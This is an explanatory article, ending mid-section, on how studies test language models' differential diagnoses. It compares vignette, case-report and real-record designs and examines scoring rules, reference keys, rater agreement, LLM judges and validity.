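# Evaluating how well language models produce differential diagnoses: vignettes, case reports, clinician comparisons and their validity

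## Differential diagnosis and what a test of it is meant to show

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions, usually ranked, that could explain a patient's findings. Doctors draw one up early in a hard case and revise it as they learn more. Researchers now test large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on the same task. They give the model a written account of a patient, ask what could be wrong, and score the list it returns.

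Two such tests were published in April 2026, and their results look hard to reconcile. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases and found failure rates on the differential-diagnosis questions that often exceeded 80%. The two groups used different tests and scored them differently.

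Journal publication also lags behind model releases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) posted a first version of the *Science* paper in December 2024, under the title *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, and the final version already mentions a successor to o1-preview.

### What the list is for

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two hours of chest pain. From that information alone, the list of possible diagnoses includes a heart attack, a clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism), a tear in the wall of the aorta (aortic dissection), pneumonia, acid reflux, and a strained muscle. Reflux is far more common than a torn aorta, but the tear can kill within hours, so it stays on the list until something rules it out.

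She then mentions that the pain sharpens when she breathes in, and that she got off a fourteen-hour flight three days ago. Her left calf is swollen. Pulmonary embolism moves to the top of the list. A heart tracing and a first blood test for heart damage come back normal. These results move a heart attack down the list but don't remove it, because that blood test can stay normal in the early hours. A CT scan of the arteries in her lungs shows a clot. Pulmonary embolism becomes the final diagnosis, the single condition her doctors settle on once the work-up is complete.

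Before reaching a diagnosis, the doctors used the list to decide which tests to order. It also kept them from treating the most likely condition too soon, which mattered because drugs that stop blood from clotting help with an embolism but can be disastrous with a torn aorta. The physician's website Peter Attia MD describes this as the stage of asking what else could be wrong, including the less likely and more dangerous alternatives. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) divides diagnosis into two activities, generating differentials and then resolving them.

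A test can assess either activity, and the right answer depends on when the question is asked. When the woman arrived, a list with heart attack first was a good list, even though she turned out not to be having one. A marker who checks only whether the final diagnosis is ranked first would count that list as a miss.

### Five kinds of test

- Vignettes are short written descriptions of patients, real or invented, prepared for teaching or testing. Rao and colleagues took theirs from the MSD Manual, an online medical reference.
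- Case reports are published accounts of real patients, usually chosen because the case was unusual or instructive. The best-known source is the clinicopathological conference (CPC) of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons through a hard case before the journal reveals the proven diagnosis.
- Simulated encounters hold information back until the model asks for it. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of clinical experts and works step by step, is a current example: Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.
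- Studies of real patient records use what hospital staff wrote down at the time. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston, at three points between arrival and admission.
- Clinician comparisons put doctors through the same cases as the model, whichever of the other designs supplied them. The doctors' performance is the clinician baseline.

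### From a score to a claim about patients

The score o1-preview gets on 143 old cases matters mainly because it might indicate how well the model would do on patients who weren't in the test. That inference depends on six premises, and a study can support some of them well and leave others unsupported.

Researchers mark a model against a reference diagnosis, which they treat as correct, so it needs to be right. A biopsy or an autopsy may settle a final diagnosis, but a reference list of possible diagnoses is less certain because deciding which conditions belong on it takes judgement. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), ten expert clinicians prepared 105 cases and listed the reasonable diagnoses for each. Each of the four programs tested suggested about two more conditions per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted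 as relevant. Marking strictly against the experts' original lists would have counted those as errors.

Credit for naming the eventual diagnosis doesn't measure whether the list also included dangerous alternatives, such as a torn aorta, so the scoring has to reward those too. In one of their vignette experiments, Brodeur and colleagues counted these "cannot-miss" conditions separately. o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, senior physicians or doctors in training. Yet on the same vignettes, it scored higher than all of them on how well it wrote up its reasoning. The reasoning scores alone would therefore give a different impression of how safe the model's lists were.

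The model must also not have seen the test cases or their answers beforehand, in training or through search. Such exposure is called data contamination, and it lets the model recall or look up a diagnosis instead of working it out. Brodeur and colleagues checked for it by comparing o1-preview's performance on cases from before and after its training data ended. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thought this check made contamination unlikely but did not rule it out. He thought only a prospective study, which enrols patients as they arrive, could do that.

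A fourth premise is that rewording the case would not change the result. A competent doctor's list does not change because the notes say "myocardial infarction" instead of "heart attack", or because the blood results come before the history. If a model's list does change, the model has prompt sensitivity, and part of its score reflects how the question happened to be phrased.

What a test shows also depends on how closely its cases resemble the patients one wants to know about. They can differ in case mix, the proportions of common, rare, mild, severe and absent disease. Published puzzles, for example, include almost no patients with a strained muscle. They can also differ in tidiness. Brodeur and colleagues concede that clinicians had curated and "cleaned up" many of the cases in existing benchmarks, including several of their own, and that this may overstate how models would do on messier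 data. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that resemblance matters. It checked popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data and found large gaps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) summarises that work as showing that a leading model's correctness on exam questions only weakly predicted its correctness on real cases, and that the ranking of models could reverse. Those benchmarks used licensing-exam questions, so the finding does not automatically apply to open-ended lists of diagnoses, but it is a reason to test resemblance rather than assume it.

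Using real records does not solve the problem either. The 76 emergency patients all came from one academic hospital, and Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, noted that the paper does not analyze where the model fails or for whom. Its errors might be spread evenly or concentrated among older patients or those with unusual symptoms, and an average would not show which.

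A study can fairly claim that a model beats doctors only if the doctors had the same information, their usual reference works, enough time, and a task close to their own job. The doctors in the Boston experiment were two specialists in internal medicine writing second opinions from the record. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often depend more on triage, where the patient should go next and immediate treatment than on diagnostic accuracy. Rao and colleagues had no doctors in their study and say that they did not design it to compare models with people, so their failure rates do not show how many doctors would have failed by the same rule.

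### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people want to draw from a score. After decades of debate, educators who assess medical students now see it as a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test itself. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, treat that interpretation as a hypothesis. An evaluator states what the score is supposed to mean, finds the weakest assumptions behind that reading, and collects evidence on those first. They write that calling a test "validated" means only that somebody has collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable.

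A test that is valid for one use is therefore not necessarily valid for another. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an exam that shows whether medical students can pass their paediatrics rotation. Good evidence for that use would not justify using the same exam to license paediatricians. Similarly, a set of CPCs may be adequate for showing that o1-preview is better than GPT-4 at CPCs but still be a poor basis for deciding whether to use either model in an emergency department.

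Cook and Hatala describe four inferences, taken from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, that lead from a test performance to a decision. The first is from the observed performance to a score, the second from that score to performance across the whole range of test tasks, the third from test performance to performance in real life, and the fourth from real-life performance to a decision. The first inference depends on the answer key and the scoring rule. Rewording the cases tests the second, since a score that depends on one phrasing does not generalise even to the same case phrased differently. The third depends on how closely the cases resemble real patients. Contamination can undermine all four, because the observed performance was then not diagnosis. An unfair clinician baseline undermines any conclusion about whether models or clinicians diagnose better.

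None of the six premises covers the last link, from performance to decision. A model might write excellent lists for real patients and change nothing, because the doctors had already thought of every condition on them. It might also do harm, if each extra condition leads to another scan. Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre that producing a good list is not the same as improving care. Adam Rodman, a senior author on the *Science* paper, made a similar point in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He said that the study validated the models' diagnostic performance and that the performance holds with real clinical data, but that this does not mean deploying the models makes a difference to patients.

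Reliability is separate from validity and narrower. It is whether the same procedure gives the same result when repeated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes the two by type of error. Random error, which scatters repeated measurements, reduces reliability, while systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction, reduces validity. Rao and colleagues ran every vignette three times on each model and found that the scores barely changed, which is good evidence of reliability. The scores would be just as consistent if the answer key contained a mistake, because the models would lose the same marks in every run.

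A measurement can be equally repeatable in two settings but support a decision in only one of them. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often raised in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies, and because treating the cancers it finds often does not help. They still use it to monitor men already diagnosed with and treated for the disease.

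### Case-based testing before language models

Researchers were testing diagnostic machines on cases before any machine could do well at them. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to describe how physicians reason. Writing in the same journal almost 67 years later, Brodeur and colleagues credit them with proposing cases as the standard for judging such machines.

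Many early diagnostic programs covered one narrow area, such as abdominal pain or meningitis. In the 1970s, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople developed INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh to cover all of internal medicine. Its knowledge base took 15 person-years to build and held profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each finding in a profile had two numbers, one for how strongly it suggested the disease and one for how often patients with the disease had it. A third number rated how important it was to explain that finding, whatever the disease.

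The program used these to rank diseases. A disease gained between 1 and 80 points for every finding it explained. It lost up to 30 for every expected finding the patient lacked, and up to 40 for every finding it left unexplained. Another disease counted as a competitor to the top-ranked one if either of the two explained every finding that the other did. The program settled on the top-ranked disease only if it led its nearest competitor by at least 90 points, slightly more than the weight of a finding that proves a disease by itself. Otherwise it asked the user more questions.

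Miller and colleagues tested it on CPCs from 1969, a year they had kept out of the program's development, so concern about contamination dates back to at least 1982. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses, 43 in total, all appeared in the knowledge base. They compared the program with the clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the cases came from, and with the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal.

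| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first on an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, against 28 for the clinicians and 35 for the discussants. It was helped by the selection of cases, which left out diseases missing from its knowledge base. Miller and colleagues reasoned that such diseases would not be a fair test. That is reasonable for studying the algorithm, but they estimated that the knowledge base covered only 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, and a working doctor also has to treat patients with the rest. The scoring was strict, because a list with the right disease in second place counted as a miss. The 78.3% for o1-preview, by contrast, counts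 a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list; the correct diagnosis came first in 52% of cases.

Miller and colleagues wrote that CPCs should not be used to validate a program for clinical use, and that INTERNIST-1 would need a prospective trial of its accuracy, its cost-effectiveness and its danger to patients. Brodeur and colleagues also call for prospective trials at the end of their paper.

By the 1990s such programs were sold commercially. Berner and colleagues tested four, Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, on 105 summaries of actual patients whom experts had chosen as diagnostically challenging. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and no program was best on every measure. On average, only 19 to 37% of the conditions on the programs' lists were relevant, and each program suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. Berner and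 colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the others.

All of these systems needed a person to put the case into terms the system accepted. INTERNIST-1 accepted only its own vocabulary of some 3,550 findings, and Berner and colleagues had to enter each case in the terms that each developer supplied. A language model can take the case as written and answer in ordinary prose, but the phrasing of the case can now affect the answer, and somebody has to decide whether that answer names the same disease as the key. The old cases still have some value. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on six of Berner's, which have never been public, reducing the risk that a model has memorised them.

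## Scoring a list of diagnoses

The rule for scoring a model's list of diagnoses can affect the result as much as the choice of model. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) used lists of ten diagnoses that three chatbots had produced in 2023 for 392 published case reports. GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 54.6% of cases and included it anywhere in its list in 86.7%. LLaMA2, a weaker model from Meta, included the correct diagnosis anywhere in its list in 54.6% of cases, the same as GPT-4's score under the stricter rule.

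### Rules that look for one diagnosis

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k conditions listed. For top-10 accuracy, a reference diagnosis listed tenth counts as much as one listed first, and the other conditions on the list don't affect the score.

Mean reciprocal rank takes order into account. Each case scores 1 divided by the position of the reference diagnosis, or 0 if it is missing, and the final score is the average over all cases. First place scores 1, second 0.5, fourth 0.25 and tenth 0.1, so moving from second to first raises the score more than moving from tenth to second. Studies of older diagnostic programs sometimes gave the plain average position instead. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* collects four such averages, from 2.3 to 10.7. A missing diagnosis has no position to include in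 that average, so a program could improve its figure by dropping the conditions it would have ranked low.

Both rules need a yes or no on whether the diagnosis is there. The Bond score, which Bond and colleagues introduced in a 2012 evaluation of diagnostic programs, grades how close the list came. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, spell out its levels:

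- 5: the list includes the correct diagnosis.
- 4: it includes something very close, but not an exact match.
- 3: it includes something closely related that might have helped in finding the diagnosis.
- 2: it includes something related that is unlikely to have helped.
- 1: nothing on it is related.

Brodeur and colleagues give the bottom grade as 0, so average Bond scores from the two groups are not comparable. Most studies report the share of lists above some cut-off anyway, and the choice of cut-off makes a large difference. If lists with a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis also count, o1-preview's 78.3% on the CPCs rises to 97.9% (140 of 143 cases) in the *Science* version. To compare o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 shared cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted lists with an exact or very close diagnosis, and o1-preview reached 88.6% and GPT-4 72.9%.

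A list can get a Bond score of 5 even if it ranks wrong diagnoses above the correct one. One CPC patient was infected with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. o1-preview listed anthrax of the skin first, tularemia second and the correct infection third. Brodeur and colleagues gave this list a 5, although it counts as a miss under top-1 accuracy, and present it as an example of o1-preview solving a case that GPT-4 could not.

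### One patient, two lists

Suppose that, before the scan, two models list possible diagnoses for the 62-year-old woman with chest pain, a swollen calf and a recent long flight. The first returns ten conditions in this order: heart attack, acid reflux, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection, strained muscle, pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), gallstones, migraine, gout. The second returns three: pulmonary embolism, heart attack, pneumonia.

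Suppose the reference diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, and the "cannot-miss" conditions are pulmonary embolism, heart attack and aortic dissection. The answer key for the whole list accepts those three plus pneumonia, reflux and a strained muscle. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a list earns credit only if it contains all six conditions and no others.

| Rule | Ten-item list | Three-item list |
|---|---|---|
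| Top-1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-5 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-10 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.25 | 1 |
| Bond score | 5 | 5 |
| Cannot-miss conditions included | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Share of the key that the list covers (recall) | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Share of the list that is in the key (precision) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| All-or-nothing credit | 0 | 0 |

The short list scores higher on top-1, top-3, reciprocal rank and precision. The long one scores higher on recall and on cannot-miss conditions, because the short list leaves out a torn aorta. Both lists get the same top-5, top-10 and Bond scores.

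Gout and migraine lower the long list's score only under precision and all-or-nothing credit. Every other rule in the table would give the same result if the last four entries were nonsense. Length helps the list a great deal. If it stopped after three entries, it would lose the pulmonary embolism and the torn aorta, and its top-10 credit would drop to 0. A grader would also have to decide whether pneumonia is "closely related" enough for a Bond score of 3. But if it stopped after six, it would match the key exactly and earn full all-or-nothing credit.

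A study that lets one side write longer lists may therefore favour that side. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the McDuff paper, checks for this. Their model AMIE, which Google tuned for diagnosis, always gave ten conditions, while the clinicians had to give at least three and gave a median of six. The researchers cut each of AMIE's lists to the length of the clinician's list for the same case. AMIE then scored 59.4%, practically the same as its top-10 accuracy of 59.1%, so the extra entries clearly did not explain AMIE's lead. Cutting a list can't add a correct answer, so the slight rise must come from some difference in how they computed the two figures. For their emergency patients, Brodeur and colleagues capped every list at five.

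### Dangerous conditions and useless ones

Brodeur and colleagues applied the cannot-miss rule to 20 teaching cases, using an earlier study's lists of dangerous conditions, which three senior physicians had verified. Two cases had no such conditions, which left 18. The models and doctors had only the information available at triage.

o1-preview's median of 92% looks reassuring, but the middle half of its results ran from 62% to 100%. In about a quarter of the cases, then, it left out more than a third of the conditions that the physicians thought nobody should miss. With 18 cases or fewer in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference from GPT-4 or the doctors, so the lack of a significant one doesn't show that they were equally safe. Brodeur and colleagues themselves list this result among the places where they found no robust improvement over earlier models.

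Revised-IDEA is a 10-point score for written reasoning. It covers the summary of the case, the differential, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the justification of the alternatives. In the same cases, o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians.

A model could earn full cannot-miss credit by naming every lethal cause of chest pain for every patient with chest pain, but acting on those lists would send many people with strained muscles for unnecessary scans. Some studies therefore have doctors judge the whole list. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* tested the company Babylon's symptom checker. Three judges graded each differential as poor, okay, good or excellent without knowing whether a doctor or the program had written it. A list could be graded poor for omitting the most important conditions or for including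 completely unrelated ones.

McDuff and colleagues split this judgement into two ratings. Specialists wrote their own list for comparison, then rated each list for appropriateness, from 1 to 5, and comprehensiveness, from 1 to 4. These ratings cover more of what a doctor wants from a differential, but they depend heavily on who does the rating and on which cases are used. Scores in the older literature varied widely. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* gives comprehensiveness scores of 22%, 30% and 89% for the same program, QMR, in three different studies.

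### All-or-nothing credit: 21 models on 29 vignettes

Rao and colleagues used the strictest of these rules. Their 29 vignettes came from the January 2025 update of the MSD Manual, which presents each case in stages, with select-all-that-apply questions at each stage. The questions cover differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management, and miscellaneous clinical reasoning. The models saw each case in the same order, with all earlier questions and answers still in view. A model that got the differential wrong still received the next findings and continued with the case.

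The 21 models ranged from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each answered every vignette three times, for 16,254 responses in all. No clinicians answered the questions. Nine medical students marked the responses, with one student per response. They matched the model's free text to the manual's answer options and gave full credit only if the response included every correct option and no incorrect one. The researchers turned off web search and did not enable optional reasoning settings. They describe the results as baseline performance, below the best these models could achieve.

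Failure rates (the share of questions not answered fully correctly) were highest for differential diagnosis, where they often exceeded 80%, and lowest for final diagnosis. Yet every model's accuracy across all questions was between 81% and 90%.

Most of that contrast comes from the scoring rule. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all eight right is 0.8^8, or about 17%, so it fails the question 83% of the time. At 90% accuracy per option it would still fail 57% of the time, and at 95% about a third. Real errors are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a case will get several options wrong together, and real questions vary in length. But any rule that requires every option to be right turns a moderate error rate per option into a much higher failure rate per question.

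The paper's other figures fit this explanation. In its regression, accuracy was 13 points above the reference group of questions for final diagnosis and 8 points below it for differential diagnosis, a gap of 21 points. If models got over 90% on final diagnosis, they must have got around 70% on differentials, which is compatible with an 80% failure rate only if the accuracy figure includes partial credit.

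The rule is also stricter for differentials than for final diagnoses. A differential requires a separate decision on every option, whereas a final diagnosis normally has one right answer, and picking it rules out the rest. Some of the gap between the two domains would therefore appear even if the model were equally good at both. The gap in partial-credit accuracy is much smaller, but it is better evidence that differentials really were harder.

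Mass General Brigham's press release for the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, says that all the models "failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time". The paper says that failure rates often exceeded 80%, and it counts a selection with one option too many as a failure, though such a selection is not necessarily an inappropriate differential. A model that adds acid reflux to an otherwise perfect list therefore gets the same failing score as one that omits a torn aorta.

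The paper concludes that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where clinicians would keep several possibilities open. That may be true, but a failure rate can't establish it, because a model fails a question whether it selects too many options or too few. Distinguishing the two would require counting omissions and additions separately.

Some comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model answered the same questions and was scored by the same rule. Newer releases generally did better than older ones from the same company. The eleven models that the researchers classed as optimised for reasoning were about 4 points more accurate than the other ten, after adjusting for question type. Of the 18 models that could take images, seven did significantly better on questions with images than on those without, and the rest showed no significant difference. Failure rates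 were highest for young adult and middle-aged patients, though the 29 vignettes included only a few patients in each age group.

### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues also combined a model's accuracy in the five domains into one score, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs (PrIME-LLM). They plotted the five accuracies on a radar chart, joined the points into a pentagon, and divided its area by the area of the pentagon for a model with 100% accuracy in every domain.

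The formula is simple to derive. Neighbouring axes are 72 degrees apart, so the pentagon consists of five triangles, each with two domain scores as sides. A triangle with sides a and b and that angle between them has an area of ½ab × sin 72°. For the perfect model each triangle has an area of ½ × sin 72°. The common factor cancels, which leaves

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

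where a₁ to a₅ are the domain scores in the order in which they sit around the plot.

If all five scores equal a, the PrIME-LLM score is a². A model with 90% in every domain gets 0.81 and one with 80% gets 0.64, so a gap of 10 points becomes one of 17. This accounts for most of the advantage the paper claims for the measure, which is that it separates models with similar accuracies. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Squaring those figures gives 0.66 and 0.81, and the reported PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Squaring also magnifies random error. PrIME-LLM ranked the models in nearly the same order as plain accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings.

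The score is meant to reward balance, and with good reason. A doctor has to get through every stage of a case, and an average can hide a stage at which a model is dangerously weak. Rao and colleagues weight the domains equally because the MSD Manual treats each stage as a necessary part of a single workflow.

But a more balanced model doesn't always get a higher pentagon score. A model with 100% in two domains and 50% in the other three averages 70%. If its two strong domains are next to each other on the plot, the products are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the score is 0.50. If a weak domain separates them, the score falls to 0.45, although only the order of the axes has changed. A model with 70% in every domain scores 0.49, which is lower than the unbalanced model's score in the first arrangement.

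A geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five scores) would favor the balanced model as intended, giving it 0.70 and the lopsided model 0.66, whatever the order of the scores. Even then, equal weights suit a system that would handle a whole case by itself better than one that only suggests diagnoses to a doctor, for which the differential score is what matters. Models with PrIME-LLM scores as high as 0.78 have those high failure rates on differentials, so the combined number does little to show this weakness, which is the paper's main concern, and the five domain scores side by side show it better.

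### Where the reference diagnosis comes from

Every rule so far assumes that the key is right. Keys come from several places, and each can be wrong in its own way.

Pathology is the strongest evidence of the correct diagnosis. McDuff and colleagues describe clinicopathological conferences as puzzles that end in a "definitive, pathology-confirmed diagnosis". But a biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, and a pathologist can misread the sample. Even a correct biopsy result proves only that the patient had the disease, not that the disease caused every symptom.

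With a teaching vignette or an ordinary case report, the key is whatever the author wrote. Independent experts wrote the MSD vignettes and peer reviewers checked them, but select-all questions require the key to be right about every option. The invented key for the woman with chest pain leaves out pericarditis, which also causes pain that sharpens on breathing in, so a model that sensibly suggests it loses marks for precision and any chance of all-or-nothing credit. Hirosawa and colleagues similarly say that many of the 10,875 "incorrect" diagnoses in their study are alternatives that a clinician would reasonably consider, or would list because they are life-threatening and need ruling out.

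A panel of experts can produce a fuller list, as Berner's ten clinicians did, but hindsight can bias their judgment. The specialists in the McDuff study read the full case report, including the answer, before writing their own differentials. They then used those differentials to judge lists from doctors and a model that had not seen the answer. Knowing the answer probably made the specialists better at spotting a missed diagnosis, but it may also have made them harsher on reasonable guesses that turned out wrong.

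Studies of real patients usually have to take the correct diagnosis from the chart. *Performance evaluation of large language models*, which deals with emergency internal medicine, used the final diagnosis on the front sheet of the medical record. If the hospital's diagnosis was wrong, a model that gave the right one would lose marks. The study also penalises hedging by giving 2 points for a correct primary diagnosis but only 1 when the model names several suspected major conditions and one of them is right. Top-k accuracy would give that second answer full credit.

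Brodeur and colleagues based their emergency patients' final diagnoses on the whole record, not just a front sheet. Two physicians independently read each record, including follow-up visits, wrote down a final diagnosis, and met to settle their differences. Follow-up reveals some mistakes that were invisible on the day, but a disease that nobody ever tested for will still be missing from the record. The same two physicians then graded the lists, so they understood the reference diagnoses well, but no outsider checked how they interpreted them.

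### Whether raters agree

Deciding whether a list contains something "very close" to the reference diagnosis takes judgement, so studies often have two people score the same answers. Raw agreement, the share of answers on which they match, can mislead when nearly all answers deserve the same mark. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

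A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Brodeur and colleagues provide a striking example. Two physicians rated the diagnostic tests that o1-preview proposed for CPC patients as exactly right, helpful or unhelpful. They gave the same rating to 113 of 130 plans, or 87%, and yet kappa was only 0.26. Suppose that each of them had handed out "exactly right" to 90% of the plans at random. They would both have said so for 81% of the plans and both have said something else for 1%, and so would have agreed on 82% by luck. The most they could add to that is 18 points, and they added about 5. Five out of 18 is roughly 0.27. (The published figure uses a version of kappa that gives part credit for near-agreement, but the effect is the same.)

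This doesn't mean that the two physicians were bad raters. Only about 1.5% of o1-preview's plans were unhelpful, so the raters had very few bad plans on which to show agreement.

| What two physicians rated | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Test plans for CPCs, Brodeur and colleagues | 87% | 0.26 |
| Differentials for CPCs, Brodeur and colleagues | 84% | 0.66 |
| Differentials for emergency patients, Brodeur and colleagues | 54% | 0.51 |
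| Differentials for case reports, Hirosawa and colleagues | 88.9% | 0.76 |

Raters agreed slightly less often on the CPC differentials than on the test plans, but kappa was far higher because the CPC scores were more spread out. Agreement on the emergency differentials is the most worrying, since the raters gave different Bond scores to nearly half of the 911 lists they both graded, even though they had written the key themselves. Real patients often have several problems at once, and their charts don't end in a clear answer as a CPC does, so this may be close to the best agreement possible.

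The main emergency result counts a score of 4 or 5 as a success, so a disagreement between the two physicians matters to it only if one scored the list 4 or higher and the other scored it 3 or lower. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but another pair might have settled on different scores, so a lead of one or two cases could depend on who did the scoring.

Rao and colleagues could not measure agreement between markers, because only one student scored each response. Different students usually marked the three runs of a vignette, however, and the average scores were still close, which is some indirect evidence that the marking was consistent. A consistently harsh student would have caused a difference between runs. This comparison would not reveal mistakes that the students shared, or disagreements that cancelled out in the averages.

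### Language models as judges

Paying physicians to mark thousands of answers is expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge instead. McDuff and colleagues used the simplest version. They split each list into single diagnoses and asked Med-PaLM 2, an earlier medical model from Google, a yes-or-no question about whether each one was the same as the true diagnosis. The resulting top-k curves were broadly similar to those based on human specialists' marking.

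A model used as a judge may favour answers that resemble its own. McDuff and colleagues compared AMIE with GPT-4 using Med-PaLM 2 as the judge, which derives from the same base model as AMIE, PaLM 2. They repeated the marking with GPT-4 and with AMIE itself as the judge, and the 2025 paper reports similar trends from all three. Since GPT-4 does not derive from PaLM 2, this is decent evidence against favouritism in this comparison. However, McDuff and colleagues note that their estimates differed from those that other studies had published for the same 70 cases, so scores from different judges can't safely be compared.

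Style can also influence human raters. Doctors write "PE" where a model writes "pulmonary embolism", and a grader who recognises whether a doctor or a model wrote a list may score it differently. For the emergency lists, Brodeur and colleagues used a separate language model to expand abbreviations and put every list in the same format. A physician compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals and found that 99 kept their meaning. The other had turned into a list of follow-up tests, which the team corrected by hand. The rewriting seems to have worked. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, the two graders answered "can't tell" 84% and 94% of the time.

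The most closely documented judge is the one used in SDBench, Microsoft's benchmark of CPCs. In SDBench, a doctor or model must request findings step by step before committing to one diagnosis. To grade the diagnoses, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o3 the full case file and a five-point scale written by physicians. A diagnosis scores 5 if it is clinically identical to the reference or more specific, 4 if it gets the core disease right but lacks a secondary detail and treatment would stay largely the same, and 3 if it has a major error, such as the wrong cause or site of the disease. A score of 4 or higher counts as correct.

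A correct diagnosis with an unrelated one added also gets a 3, and so counts as wrong. Under the Bond score, the extra entry would not lower the mark. Penalizing it makes sense in a test of final diagnoses, where the doctor is supposed to have made up their mind, but would be a poor way to mark a differential.

To check the judge, physicians at Microsoft independently graded 56 diagnoses from the company's system, MAI-DxO, and 56 from human doctors. Kappa between the judge and the physicians was 0.70 for the MAI-DxO answers and 0.87 for the doctors' answers. The judge and the physicians disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, so raw agreement was about 96%. The lower kappa for MAI-DxO may have the same cause as with the test plans, since most of its answers were correct and the agreement expected by chance was therefore high.

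In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the judge had been too strict and had marked a correct diagnosis as wrong. Such strictness may not lower everyone's scores equally, because a judge that requires the exact cause or site will penalize people who write briefly the most. In one of the paper's examples, one doctor writes "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's lining, and another names the species of bacterium, although both would treat the patient identically. o3 was also the model underneath the main version of MAI-DxO, so the judge was in effect scoring answers from its own model family. The check found little sign of leniency, though with 56 answers on each side it could only have detected a large bias. An error rate of around 4% is too small to explain a big gap between a model and doctors, but it could easily reverse a two-point gap between two models.

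### Scoring by predictability

Hirosawa and colleagues tried to do without a verdict altogether. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, so one can feed it a case description followed by "The final diagnosis is" and measure how strongly it expects a particular diagnosis to come next. The measure is conditional perplexity. For a diagnosis made up of N pieces of text (tokens), it is

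perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of the log probabilities of the N tokens )

with each probability conditional on the case and on the tokens before it. A low value means that the model found the diagnosis predictable. For one patient with a lump in the soft tissue two years after surgery for pancreatic cancer, "metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 9.0, and the most predictable wrong diagnosis on the list, "fibroma or myofibroma", scored 148.5.

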